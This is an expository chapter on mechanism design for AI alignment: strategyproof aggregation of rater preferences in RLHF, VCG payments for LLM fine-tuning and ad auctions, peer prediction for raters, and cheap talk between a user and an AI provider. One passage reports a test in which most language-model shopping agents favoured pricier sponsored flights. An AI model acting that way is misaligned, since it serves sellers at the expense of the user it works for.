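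With several dimensions, a designer can take a separate median for each. This is strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one dimension does not depend on the others. Consider a chatbot with one setting for length and one for technicality, both from 0 to 10. Two users ask for a length of 2, one with a technicality of 3 and the other with 9. A third user wants 8 on both, but prefers plain language if answers are short. If the third user is honest, the medians are 2 and 8, and the chatbot gives short, technical answers. By claiming to want a technicality of 3, this user gets short, plain answers. If people's dislike grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and the dimensions may interact in any way, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous wishes are dictatorships.

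Separate medians can also produce a combination that makes no sense. If three people each want all 100 words of an answer to go to a different topic, the median for every topic is zero words. Computer scientists have designed rules that add phantom votes and adjust them until the medians total 100 words. These rules are strategyproof if people care only about how many words go to the wrong topics.

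### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues built an RLHF method on separate medians. As in their examples about detail and humor, each rater has a weight for each feature of an answer. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit each rater separately. It computes one MLE per rater, using only that rater's comparisons.
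2. Build a confidence set around each estimate. This set holds all the weights that remain plausible given the data. Its radius is about √((d + log(k/δ))/n) for d features, k raters, n comparisons per rater and an accepted error probability of δ. It is narrow in directions where the compared answers differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed.
3. Take the medians. The algorithm picks one plausible set of weights for each rater and finds the median weight on each feature. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
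4. Optimize against the worst case. It scores each way the model could behave by the least favorable plausible median, then chooses the behavior with the highest score.

For example, suppose humor ranges from −1 to 1 and three raters' estimated weights on it are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, each accurate to within 0.1. The median lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the model learns to be as funny as it can. If the middle estimate is 0.05 instead, the median could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Either a positive or a negative level of humor could then do harm, so the worst-case rule sets humor to zero.

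Taking the median of the raters' weights means the cycling enthusiast can no longer make the model worthless by exaggerating about bullet points. Ten of the eleven raters gave bullet points no weight, so the median weight is zero whatever the eleventh reports. The median weight for mentions of cycling is also zero, although the enthusiast honestly wanted them.

The guarantee assumes that the achievable features fill a box, meaning that the model can reach any combination of feature averages within fixed limits. In a box, the system can settle each feature without sacrificing another. Otherwise it has to trade features off, and raters can influence the trade-off by misreporting their weights. Take the earlier choice between answer a, with 1/2 on both detail and humor, and answer b, with 3/4 on detail and 0 on humor. Three raters have weights on detail and humor of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.9) and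 (0.6, 0.2). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so a wins by 0.50 to 0.45. The first rater prefers b, and can cut the median weight on humor to 0.2 by claiming not to care about it. Answer b then wins by 0.45 to 0.40. If the model could also give an answer with 3/4 on both features, it would do so and this conflict would disappear. The assumption is a serious limitation because chatbots often face trade-offs, such as the one between being very short and being complete.

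Where it holds, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

A rater might still gain by lying, because estimation errors can shift a median in ways the rater could exploit. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from each rater cuts the bound on this gain to a tenth. The factor κ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the behaviors the model could learn. Guarantees for RLHF usually require good data only about the best behavior, but here the data must cover every behavior the model could learn, because a lie could steer it toward any of them. Raters cannot change κ, because it depends on which pairs they see and not on how they answer.

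The second guarantee concerns social welfare. Average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the data cover the best behavior. This applies if raters are honest, and also if each uses a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The method can therefore escape the 1/k limit on strategyproof RLHF, because the box assumption excludes the elections that the proof of that limit relies on.

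The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. To keep the second term steady when going from 10 raters to 100, a developer needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons from each rater.

The first term shrinks only if the median and average weights converge. They do when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. In the college-admissions example, suppose nine in ten raters give mentions of the Pell Grant a weight of −0.1 and the other one gives them 2. The average is 0.11, but the median is −0.1. Adding more raters in these proportions doesn't change the median, so the chatbot still learns to avoid the subject.

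### Impact space and menus

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses the same kind of weights but assumes that the system already has each person's reported weights, leaving aside how to estimate them. It describes a model by its impact, which is the average over all the questions the model will face of

(probability of choosing the first option − 1/2) × (features of the first option − features of the second).

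A person's welfare is the sum of the model's impact on each feature times the weight they give that feature. Zero means the model does no better for them than flipping coins. For example, suppose half the questions offer one extra point of detail and the other half offer one extra point of humor. A model that picks the more detailed answer 90 percent of the time and flips a coin about humor has an impact of 0.2 on detail and 0 on humor. Someone who gives detail a weight of 1 gains 0.2, and someone who gives it −1 loses 0.2.

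Welfare is a weighted sum of a model's impacts, although it depends on the model's internal parameters in a complicated way. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. A designer can therefore choose the impacts first and then work out which model produces them.

The menu description of strategyproof rules carries over to this space, with impacts as the items. The median thermostat is a simple example of how menus work. Each occupant's menu contains every temperature between the other two reports:

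| Occupant's ideal | Menu set by the other two | Favorite on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 to 25 | 20 |
| 20 | 18 to 25 | 20 |
| 25 | 18 to 20 | 20 |

A lie cannot add anything to the liar's own menu, so it can never get them an item they like more. But everyone shares one room, or one model, so the menus must always lead everyone to the same item, which is difficult to arrange. No one has found an explicit description of all the rules that achieve this, even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

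### Voting question by question

One family of rules makes honesty the best reply by holding a separate vote on each question the model will face. The system uses each person's report only to determine which option they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Any voting rule works if an extra vote never hurts the option it supports and a unanimous vote always wins. A person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question, and their vote on one question affects only that question. Voting honestly gives them the best result they can get on each question, and therefore the best total.

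Discarding strength can make everyone worse off. Imagine that Ann, Ben and Cal share an assistant that orders their groceries. Ann is allergic to nuts, Ben to milk and Cal to eggs. Each gets 3 points if the assistant leaves out the food they are allergic to, and 1 point for each of the other two foods that it buys. Majority votes put all three foods in the basket:

| Rule | Expected points for each person |
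|---|---|
| Majority vote on each food | 2 |
| A random person decides about each food | 2.33 |
| A coin flip for each food | 2.5 |
| Leave out all three foods | 3 |

All three would prefer to reverse all the decisions they made by majority vote. If they bargained over the foods together, they could agree on an empty basket, but each would then have a reason to exaggerate their interest in the other foods.

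### Random choice inside one model

Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows their preferences, also makes honesty the best reply. Drawing a new person for each question gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all questions, but a single draw makes the results more uneven. In the grocery example, a single draw gives the chosen person 5 points and the others 1 each.

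*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that one model can carry out this rule, without training a separate model for each person and choosing among them at random. If 70 of 100 people prefer the first of two options, drawing a person at random selects it 70 percent of the time. A model that chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula does the same if it scores that option about 0.85 points higher. With many questions, a single set of weights may be unable to match every percentage, but it can match the overall impact, so each person's expected welfare is the same as under the lottery. In some cases, such as when everyone agrees on a question, a model may only be able to come arbitrarily close, because an exact match would require an infinite gap in score.

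Pooled RLHF also amounts to a random draw when raters are perfectly consistent, but otherwise raters can gain by exaggerating. The single-model method removes this incentive by turning each person's preference into a definite choice before averaging. To use it, a developer has to keep each rater's data separate and collect enough to know what that rater would choose.

The paper calculated how much welfare random dictatorship loses on four datasets of real choices, as a share of the greatest possible improvement over coin flips. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question.

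| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses are larger where people disagree more. On the average kidney question, about 83 percent of people were in the majority, compared with about 70 percent on trolley problems. Welfare also varied less from person to person than under standard RLHF or the rule that maximizes total welfare, at least when the models' choices were close to deterministic.

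The figures depend on how accurately the researchers estimated what each person wanted. In a separate test, weights fitted to some of a person's choices predicted 88 percent of their other choices about kidneys, but only 60 percent about trolley problems, where a coin flip would get 50 percent. Some of the apparent disagreement about trolley problems may therefore be noise, which would make random dictatorship look worse than it is. The food data came from only 19 people.

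Random dictatorship also makes outcomes unpredictable. This does little harm when a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days, but a patient who misses out on a kidney because of a random draw gets little comfort from knowing that the rule works well on average.

### When one person hardly matters

Designers can also settle for a rule under which lying hardly pays in a large population. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, define a standard for this. Choose any small amount ε, and any distribution of other people's reports in which every possible report has some chance of occurring. A rule is strategyproof in the large if, once the population is big enough,

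E[u(honest report)] ≥ E[u(any other report)] − ε,

where the average E assumes that the others' reports are independent draws from that distribution.

One kind of government bond auction fails this standard and another meets it. If winners pay their own bids, someone who values a bond at 100 dollars and expects bids above 80 to win should bid 81, however many bidders there are. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, one bidder among thousands can barely move it and does well to bid honestly. A bidder can still gain by misreporting in some cases. For example, if there are exactly two bonds per bidder and every other bidder wants two at 100 dollars, asking for one instead of two leaves a bond unsold and drives the price to zero. The standard disregards such cases because the bidder would need to know almost exactly what everyone else will do.

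Azevedo and Budish prove that if no one ever prefers what another person receives under a rule, the possible gain from lying shrinks as the population grows. A liar receives what the rule would give someone else, which they do not prefer, so they can gain only by slightly changing the overall pattern of reports. That possible gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times as large cuts it to about a tenth.

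The evidence that Azevedo and Budish review fits this distinction. Researchers have documented harmful misreporting under every rule they classify as manipulable in the large, including several for assigning school places and university courses. In single-price auctions, studies found that bidders understated their values very little, even when there were as few as 13 of them.

Designers give up little by requiring a rule to be strategyproof in the large. If a rule has an equilibrium whose outcomes change smoothly with people's beliefs, some rule that meets this standard gives nearly the same outcomes. The construction resembles the revelation principle, but the designer does not need to know people's beliefs in advance. The system estimates the distribution of preferences from the reports, then plays each person's equilibrium strategy for them.

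When a system uses each person's reports to personalize what that person gets, a large population does not remove the incentive to misreport. A user who skips an enjoyable cat video to avoid ten more gains as much on a service with a billion users as on one with a hundred, so such a recommender is manipulable in the large.

When everyone shares one outcome, no one can envy anyone else, so nearly any rule that treats people alike passes a test for envy. Suppose a thermostat averages the temperatures reported by a building's 1,000 occupants. Someone who wants 25 degrees and reports 30 warms the rooms by 0.005 degrees, which is not worth any effort. But an honest report has just as little effect, so people who find it easy to report an extreme temperature may do so anyway. If they all do, the combined distortion can reach about a quarter of the scale, and it does not shrink as the number of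 occupants grows.

The standard also assumes that people report independently. An organized group, or one person with many accounts, has the combined influence of all its members or accounts. The number of raters who influence a particular kind of answer may also be much smaller than the total. If a developer has 5,000 raters but only five have judged answers about a rare disease, each of the five may strongly influence how the model answers patients who ask about it.

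## Paying for honest reports

A median or a question-by-question vote keeps people honest by ignoring how strongly they feel. If people can pay, a system can take strength of feeling into account by charging them for the influence they gain from claiming to feel strongly.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard method, VCG, between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much each option is worth to them in money. The system picks the option x* with the highest total, then charges each person the loss that their report imposes on the others:

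payment = max over x of (sum of the others' values for x) − (sum of the others' values for x*).

Suppose option A is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben or Cal, while option B is worth 6 to Ben, 3 to Cal and nothing to Ann. A wins by 10 to 9. Without Ann, the others would have had B, worth 9 to them, so Ann pays 9 and comes out 1 ahead. If Ben claims that B is worth 8 to him, B wins by 11 to 10. Without Ben, A would have won and the others would have got 10 instead of 3, so Ben pays the difference of 7 for an option worth 6 to him.

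Honesty is the best reply whatever the others report. The first term of the payment does not depend on a person's own report, so all they can affect is

(their true value for x*) + (the others' reported values for x*).

Suppose each person is paid the total value that the others report. Each person then does best when the system maximizes their own true value plus the others' reported values. The system maximizes the total of the reported values, so an honest report makes it maximize exactly this sum. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to rules with payments.

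VCG also accounts for how strongly people care, which the median thermostat could not. In the office with ideals of 18, 20 and 25, if the third occupant loses three dollars' worth of comfort for each degree away from their ideal and the others lose one, VCG sets the room to 25. It charges the third occupant 10 dollars, the difference between the 12 dollars' worth of comfort the other two lose at 25 and the 2 they would have lost without the third. Had the third occupant lost only one dollar's worth per degree but claimed three, they would have paid 10 dollars to avoid 5 dollars' worth of discomfort.

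### The limits of VCG

In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that payments can support only a narrow family of rules. If at least three options can win, people may value them at any amount, and the rule does not use chance, then every strategyproof rule picks the option x with the highest value of

w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x).

Here v is a person's reported value, and the designer fixes the weights w and the bonus c for each option before anyone reports. Dobzinski and Nisan's *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* describes these rules as weighted variants of VCG. If only one person's weight is above zero, the rule is a dictatorship.

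Payments cannot guarantee honest reports under a rule that maximizes the lowest utility, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do. Suppose Ben values A at 4 and B at 8. If Ann values A at 6 and B at 2, the rule picks A, which gives the worse-off person 4. If she values A at 10 and B at 5, it picks B, which gives the worse-off person 5. Ann will report honestly in the first case only if A costs her at most 4 more than B, and in the second only if A costs her at least 5 more, so no prices keep her honest in both.

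Roberts's theorem depends on values having no limits. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two people, three options and values between 0 and 1, where payments can support a rule outside the family the theorem describes. Designers who limit reward scores may therefore have a little more freedom.

VCG payments also do not balance. If Ben and Cal shared the 9 that Ann pays, Ben could raise her payment to 9.90 without changing the winner by claiming 6.90 instead of 6. If the operator keeps the money, it has a similar reason to invent a report. In other cases VCG runs a deficit. If the piano is worth 0.2 to Erika and 0.6 to Peter, VCG charges Peter 0.2 and pays Erika 0.6, so someone else must supply 0.4, the entire gain from the trade.

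Groups can easily defeat the method. If Ben and Cal both claim that B is worth 11, B wins by 22 to 10. B would still win by 11 to 10 if either report were removed, so neither of them pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

A more basic objection is that willingness to pay is a poor measure of preference when people have unequal wealth. Suppose a student who needs a Pell Grant can spare 20 dollars to keep it in the college-admissions chatbot's answers, and a wealthier customer would pay 30 dollars for slightly shorter ones. VCG drops the grant, although the student loses far more than the customer gains. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem to people whose utility is not simply value minus payment. For a broad class of such preferences, if no one can lose by taking part and no one gets a subsidy, payments can make honest reporting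 everyone's best choice only under rules that maximize a weighted sum of willingness to pay. A designer could give poorer people more weight, but not based on the incomes they report, since people would then have a reason to understate them.

### Charging for influence over a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups, such as the hospitals in a city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer trains for the highest total reward, minus a penalty for differing from the initial model. Reward models have a fixed scale, so a group cannot gain influence by multiplying its scores, but it can pretend to value its least favorite answer less than it does. Without payments, this lie helps the group regardless of what the others report, as long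 as the group prefers some answers to others and places at least a little value on each.

Sun and colleagues charge each group for the reward that the others lose and for any extra drift its report causes. They prove that each group's best reply is then to report both its size and its preferences honestly. For common drift penalties, any other payment that achieves this can differ from theirs only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

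To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to train one extra model for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The developer can instead reuse versions saved during the main run, but this no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Training the extra models only part of the way preserves the incentive to report honestly, but the developer may end up owing money to some groups.

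In tests with Llama 2, an open language model, one simulated group cared about harmlessness and the other about humor. Without payments, a group gained by exaggerating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but with payments, honest reporting was its best choice in every case. The researchers chose among blends of already trained models instead of training a new one for each report, and no people took part. The tests therefore confirm the calculation but provide little evidence about how people would respond to such charges.

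Advertising is a more natural setting for payments, because advertisers already pay for influence. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction for advertisers who want a chatbot to mention them. Ordinary VCG fails here because it requires the system to find the best of all possible replies, and if the system misses it, an advertiser may gain by lying.

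MOSAIC generates a small set of candidate replies and asks each advertiser what each one is worth to it. It then draws one at random, favoring replies that the advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to write. The payments fit this random rule exactly, so honesty is the best reply even with very few candidates. For example, suppose two replies would be equally likely without a certain advertiser, which values the one that mentions it at 2 and the other at 0. With the system's balance between advertisers and the original model set to 1, the results are:

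| Claimed value of the mention | Chance of the mention | Expected payment | Expected gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| 2 (honest) | 88% | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.60 | 1.36 |

If the advertiser stayed out, it would expect to gain 1. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers each, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the ideal distribution, provided the system knew what the advertisers sold when it wrote the candidates. Soumalias and colleagues estimated that this takes about as much computing as five ordinary queries. An advertiser can still lose overall, because its rivals can pay for replies that harm it whether or not it takes part. The user reports nothing, and the system protects the user's interests only by staying close to the original model.

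*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a separate auction for each segment of a reply. The auction counts the value of ordinary content as part of social welfare and admits an ad only if it increases total welfare. *Inference Auctions* (2026) uses VCG to charge users who compete for a model's computing time. The provider can calculate each user's payment by recomputing the schedule without that user's bids, which is much easier than retraining a model.

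All these methods need people to put a price on what they want. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) replaces prices with comparisons. In its main example, a grid operator pays households to use electricity at different times. Households may not know what it costs them to delay the laundry, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The operator estimates each household's costs from its choices and uses the estimates to calculate VCG payments. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so asking four times as many questions halves it. The operator must already know how consistently each household chooses, because it could otherwise mistake consistent choices for high costs.

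### Scoring raters against one another

Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment rules are often impractical for RLHF. VCG is little use when paid raters do not care what the model does, because they would honestly report that every answer is worth nothing to them, which does not help the developer choose. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that such raters mean no harm but will answer at random to save effort if no one monitors them.

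Paying raters when their reports agree can reward honesty, but it can also penalize honest raters who have unusual experiences. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two workers each earn 1 if their reports match and lose 1 if they don't. An honest worker can expect 0.54, a lazy one 0 and a liar −0.74. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85 percent of the time with a good product and 45 percent of the time with a bad one. After a bad experience, a buyer should still put the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 54 percent, so falsely reporting a good experience is more likely to produce a match.

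Their solution, peer prediction, treats a report as a forecast of someone else's report. After a report of a good experience, the system gives the next buyer a 71 percent chance of reporting one too. After a bad report, it uses 54 percent. The first buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what the next buyer actually reports. For someone who had a bad experience:

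| Report | Score if the next report is good | Score if the next report is bad | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Good | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The operator can add a constant so that no one owes money, and can scale up the scores to reward effort. Trying the product before reporting raises the expected score by only about 0.02 points, compared with always claiming a good experience. If a reporter would need 10 cents to make up for the effort of trying it, the operator must pay more than 4 dollars per point.

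Peer prediction requires the operator to know all these probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, instead asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. People therefore earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Honesty pays because people's own experience is evidence of what others have experienced, and each person has reason to think that the group as a whole will underestimate how common their own experience is.

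With many buyers of the same product, 55 percent report a bad experience if the product is bad, but the average prediction is 37.4 percent, so the answer "bad" scores 0.39. If the product is good, 15 percent report a bad experience and the average prediction is 31.1 percent, so "bad" scores −0.73. A buyer who had a bad experience thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the product is bad, so they expect a score of 0.15 from answering "bad" and −0.19 from answering "good".

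This advantage shrinks when everyone already knows how opinions are split, or when people give the same answer for different reasons, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes. The truth serum also works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024).

### Agreement without information

Peer prediction makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but there are also dishonest equilibria. If every buyer reports a good experience regardless of what happened, each scores −0.34, which is better than the honest buyers' average of −0.63. No buyer gains by being the only one to report differently, and the operator learns nothing from the reports. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) identifies such equilibria as one of the main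 obstacles to using peer prediction, and suggests that they may partly explain why people in laboratory experiments are not always honest.

Designers have tried to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) does this partly by using a different scoring formula. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's result that the truth serum's average score for answers is highest when everyone is honest, provided the group is large and its members start from the same beliefs.

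Multi-task versions use several questions to detect agreement that doesn't depend on the item being rated. In a simple form of Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 method, two raters earn 1 if they agree about the same item and lose 1 if their answers about two different items match. Raters who always say "good" gain 1 and lose 1, so they earn nothing. In the product example, honest raters agree 62.5 percent of the time about the same product and 54.5 percent of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08 on average. The operator does not need to know the probabilities.

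But raters can also coordinate on a real feature of the answers that is easy to see, such as length. Suppose two raters always choose the longer of two chatbot answers, which appears on the left half the time. They always agree about the same pair and match on different pairs only half the time, so they earn 0.5 without reading the answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when such shortcuts exist, no method in a broad class of peer-prediction methods can always make honesty the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Paying raters based only on occasional checks against a known correct answer gives the same incentive with fewer checks than combining those checks with peer prediction.

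*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested checks of this kind on 90 online workers, who earned a bonus if they answered all the hidden check questions correctly. Real comparisons with a nearly certain answer identified careful workers better than questions that told workers which answer to choose. Such checks are less useful against a strategic rater, who can answer the obvious questions honestly and lie about the contested ones.

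### Raters who care about the result

The proof for peer prediction assumes that raters get nothing from their reports except the payment. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that this literature generally makes the same assumption. Even a small payment can make honesty the better choice for a rater who has nothing to gain from lying. But if a point is worth 10 dollars, the lie in the product example costs only about 60 cents. An activist who would pay 100 dollars for a model that favors their cause will accept that loss if the lie makes such a model even 1 percentage point more likely.

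Larger payments reduce the problem without removing it, even when the operator can later check the reports against the facts. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied experts who advise a city on flood barriers and have a stake in what it builds. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of a flood is 30 percent. The city pays 100 dollars minus 100 times the squared error of the forecast, and the expert's outside benefit rises steadily from nothing for a forecast of 0 to 20 dollars for a forecast of 100 percent. Apart from a constant, a forecast of r brings an expected

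20r − 100(r − 0.3)²,

which is largest at r = 0.4. Doubling the payments brings the best forecast down to 35 percent, but no finite payment brings it to 30. The penalty for a very small lie is tiny because it depends on the square of the error, while the benefit is proportional to the lie.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this holds for every payment rule whenever the decision depends on the reports at all. The worst-case distortion is at least proportional to the experts' total stake divided by the payment budget, and it grows with the decision's sensitivity to the reports. Their method comes close to this limit by concentrating payments where a change in the forecasts would change the decision most. They know of no peer-prediction method that handles outside stakes, so a developer who cannot check reports against later facts has even less protection.

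Paying for honest reports works better when an expert's stake in the outcome comes from a bribe. A construction company will bribe an expert to exaggerate only if the larger barrier is worth more to it than the bribe. With a large enough budget, the city can reward honest forecasts so well that any bribe big enough to sway the experts would exceed what the company stands to gain, which removes the distortion completely. This does not work on an activist who wants the result for its own sake, because no one has to bribe them to lie.

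## One user and a system with a different objective

Even with no other users to outvote or outbid, a system's only user has a motive to misreport their preferences if the system pursues a different objective. The user knows what they want, the system decides what to do, and each takes into account that the other's objective is slightly different.

Commercial services often have different objectives from their users. A company that answers questions with a language model pays for the computation, so it wants to spend less on each answer than the user would like. Users then have a reason to describe every question as difficult and urgent. A video service that sells advertising wants people to watch for longer than they would choose to, so someone may hide an interest that would keep them watching late into the night. A shopping assistant may serve sellers as well as buyers. Shopifreaks' *AI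 shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 language models booked flights. Fifteen of them favored a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this situation. An informed sender communicates by cheap talk with a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Here the user is the sender and the AI system is the receiver.

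Suppose an assistant can spend any amount of effort on a question, from 0 for an instant reply to 1 for the longest analysis it offers. Let t be the effort the provider would choose if it knew everything the user knows about how much the answer matters. The user doesn't pay for the computation and wants t + b, where b measures how far the two objectives differ. The provider knows b but not t, and considers every t between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the assistant spends effort a, the losses are

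system: (a − t)²  user: (a − t − b)².

Honest reporting cannot last. If b is 0.1 and the system treats every report as true, a user with a t of 0.4 will report 0.5 to get the effort they want. If the system learns to subtract 0.1, the user will report 0.6. The user can add back any correction the system applies until the report reaches the top of the scale.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the possible values of t fall into intervals, and the user's message reveals only which interval t is in. The system then chooses the midpoint of that interval, which is its best guess of t.

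The boundaries between intervals follow from the user's incentives. A user whose t lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, because otherwise people just to one side of it would switch. Indifference means that the effort this user wants lies halfway between the two actions. If x, y and z are three successive boundaries, the actions are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2, so

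y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4,

which rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths must add up to 1:

N × L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

L must be positive, so the system can tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

When b is 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so only two fit. The first runs from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0.3 to 1. The user can convey only "this is minor" or "this matters", no matter how they phrase it, and the assistant responds with an effort of 0.15 or 0.65. A user with a t of 0.3 wants an effort of 0.4, halfway between the two. If b were 0.01, seven intervals would fit. If b is 0.25 or more, two intervals do not fit, and the assistant learns nothing from what the user says.

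The limit is an upper bound, because there is also always an equilibrium in which the system ignores whatever the user says. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, point out that every equilibrium has a version in which people truthfully name the interval they are in, but that this is not an obviously natural way to use language. In practice, a user who means "this matters" may say "this is the most important question I have ever asked", and the system will interpret it as "this matters".

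Users are worse off for being able to exaggerate. With b at 0.1, the system's average loss in the two-message equilibrium is

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031,

and the user's is higher by b², or about 0.041. If all users were honest and the system believed them, the system would lose nothing and users would lose only 0.01. But each user would then gain by asking for a little more.

### What a binding rule changes

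The system in this model responds to each message with whatever action best serves its objective at that point. A system that can commit to a rule in advance does much better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that when b is at most 1/2, the best such rule lets the user choose any action up to 1 − b. No randomized rule does better.

When b is 0.1, users may choose any effort up to 0.9. Those with a t below 0.8 take exactly what they want, which is 0.1 more than the provider would like. The rest take 0.9. The system's average loss is

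0.8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.1³/3 ≈ 0.0087.

The cap restrains users whose t is between 0.8 and 1. It is set at 0.9, their average, because the provider would choose that effort for them if it knew only that they were in that group. Below the cap, the provider accepts a small, predictable excess in return for effort that closely follows the user's needs. Users benefit even more, as their average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.0027.

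Goltsman and colleagues also studied a neutral mediator, who hears the user's report in private and recommends an action that the system is free to reject. A mediator who only passed on the report, or blurred it, would be useless, because users can be vague without help. The mediator has to add noise by choosing at random between a low and a high recommendation, so that the system can't work out exactly what the user said. The system's average losses under the four arrangements are:

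| Difference b | No information | Cheap talk | Best mediator | Free choice up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

When the two objectives differ only slightly, the mediator hardly helps. Longer conversations do not help much either, because no conversation, however long, can do better than the best mediator. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the system committing to a rule. When the difference is 0.25, talk conveys nothing, but a binding rule still halves the loss.

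A provider could implement this rule as an effort setting with a published maximum. By the revelation principle, it could instead ask users for t and promise to add 0.1, up to the maximum, and they would report t honestly. Either way, the provider will be tempted to break the rule, because a user who sets the effort to 0.5 has revealed a t of 0.4, and the provider would then prefer to spend 0.4. If users suspect that it secretly does so, they will choose a higher setting, and the interaction will become cheap talk again.

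Publishing a rule is therefore enough only if users can tell whether the provider follows it, or trust that something forces it to. The rule also has to cover other uses of the same information. If the provider treats a high setting as a sign that someone would pay for a more expensive plan, people have a reason to choose a lower setting. They also have a reason to do so if the provider keeps the rule fixed for a month and then lowers the cap for heavy users.

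The exact cap depends on the model's assumptions, especially that b is known and the same for everyone. The comparison also leaves out payments. A provider that charged for extra computation would give users a reason to want less of it, which would reduce b.

### How much people reveal in experiments

The theory predicts that people will convey less information as interests diverge, and never more than the intervals allow. Experiments support only the first prediction.

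Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper they published in 2006, had a sender see a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and send a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the action exceeded it by a fixed amount. The theory's predictions for the four amounts they tested were:

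| Excess the sender wants | The most the sender can convey in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number |
| 1.2 | Whether the number is at most 3 |
| 2 | Whether the number is 1 |
| 4 | Nothing |

Messages became less informative as the excess grew, and receivers relied on them less. But even when senders wanted an excess of 4, messages and actions still followed the true number to some extent. When these senders sent "5", the true number was 1 in 44 percent of cases and 5 in 29 percent. If messages had carried no information, each number would have come up 20 percent of the time. Both results have a simple explanation, since a sender who saw 1 and added the full 4 would send "5", and so would an honest sender who saw 5.

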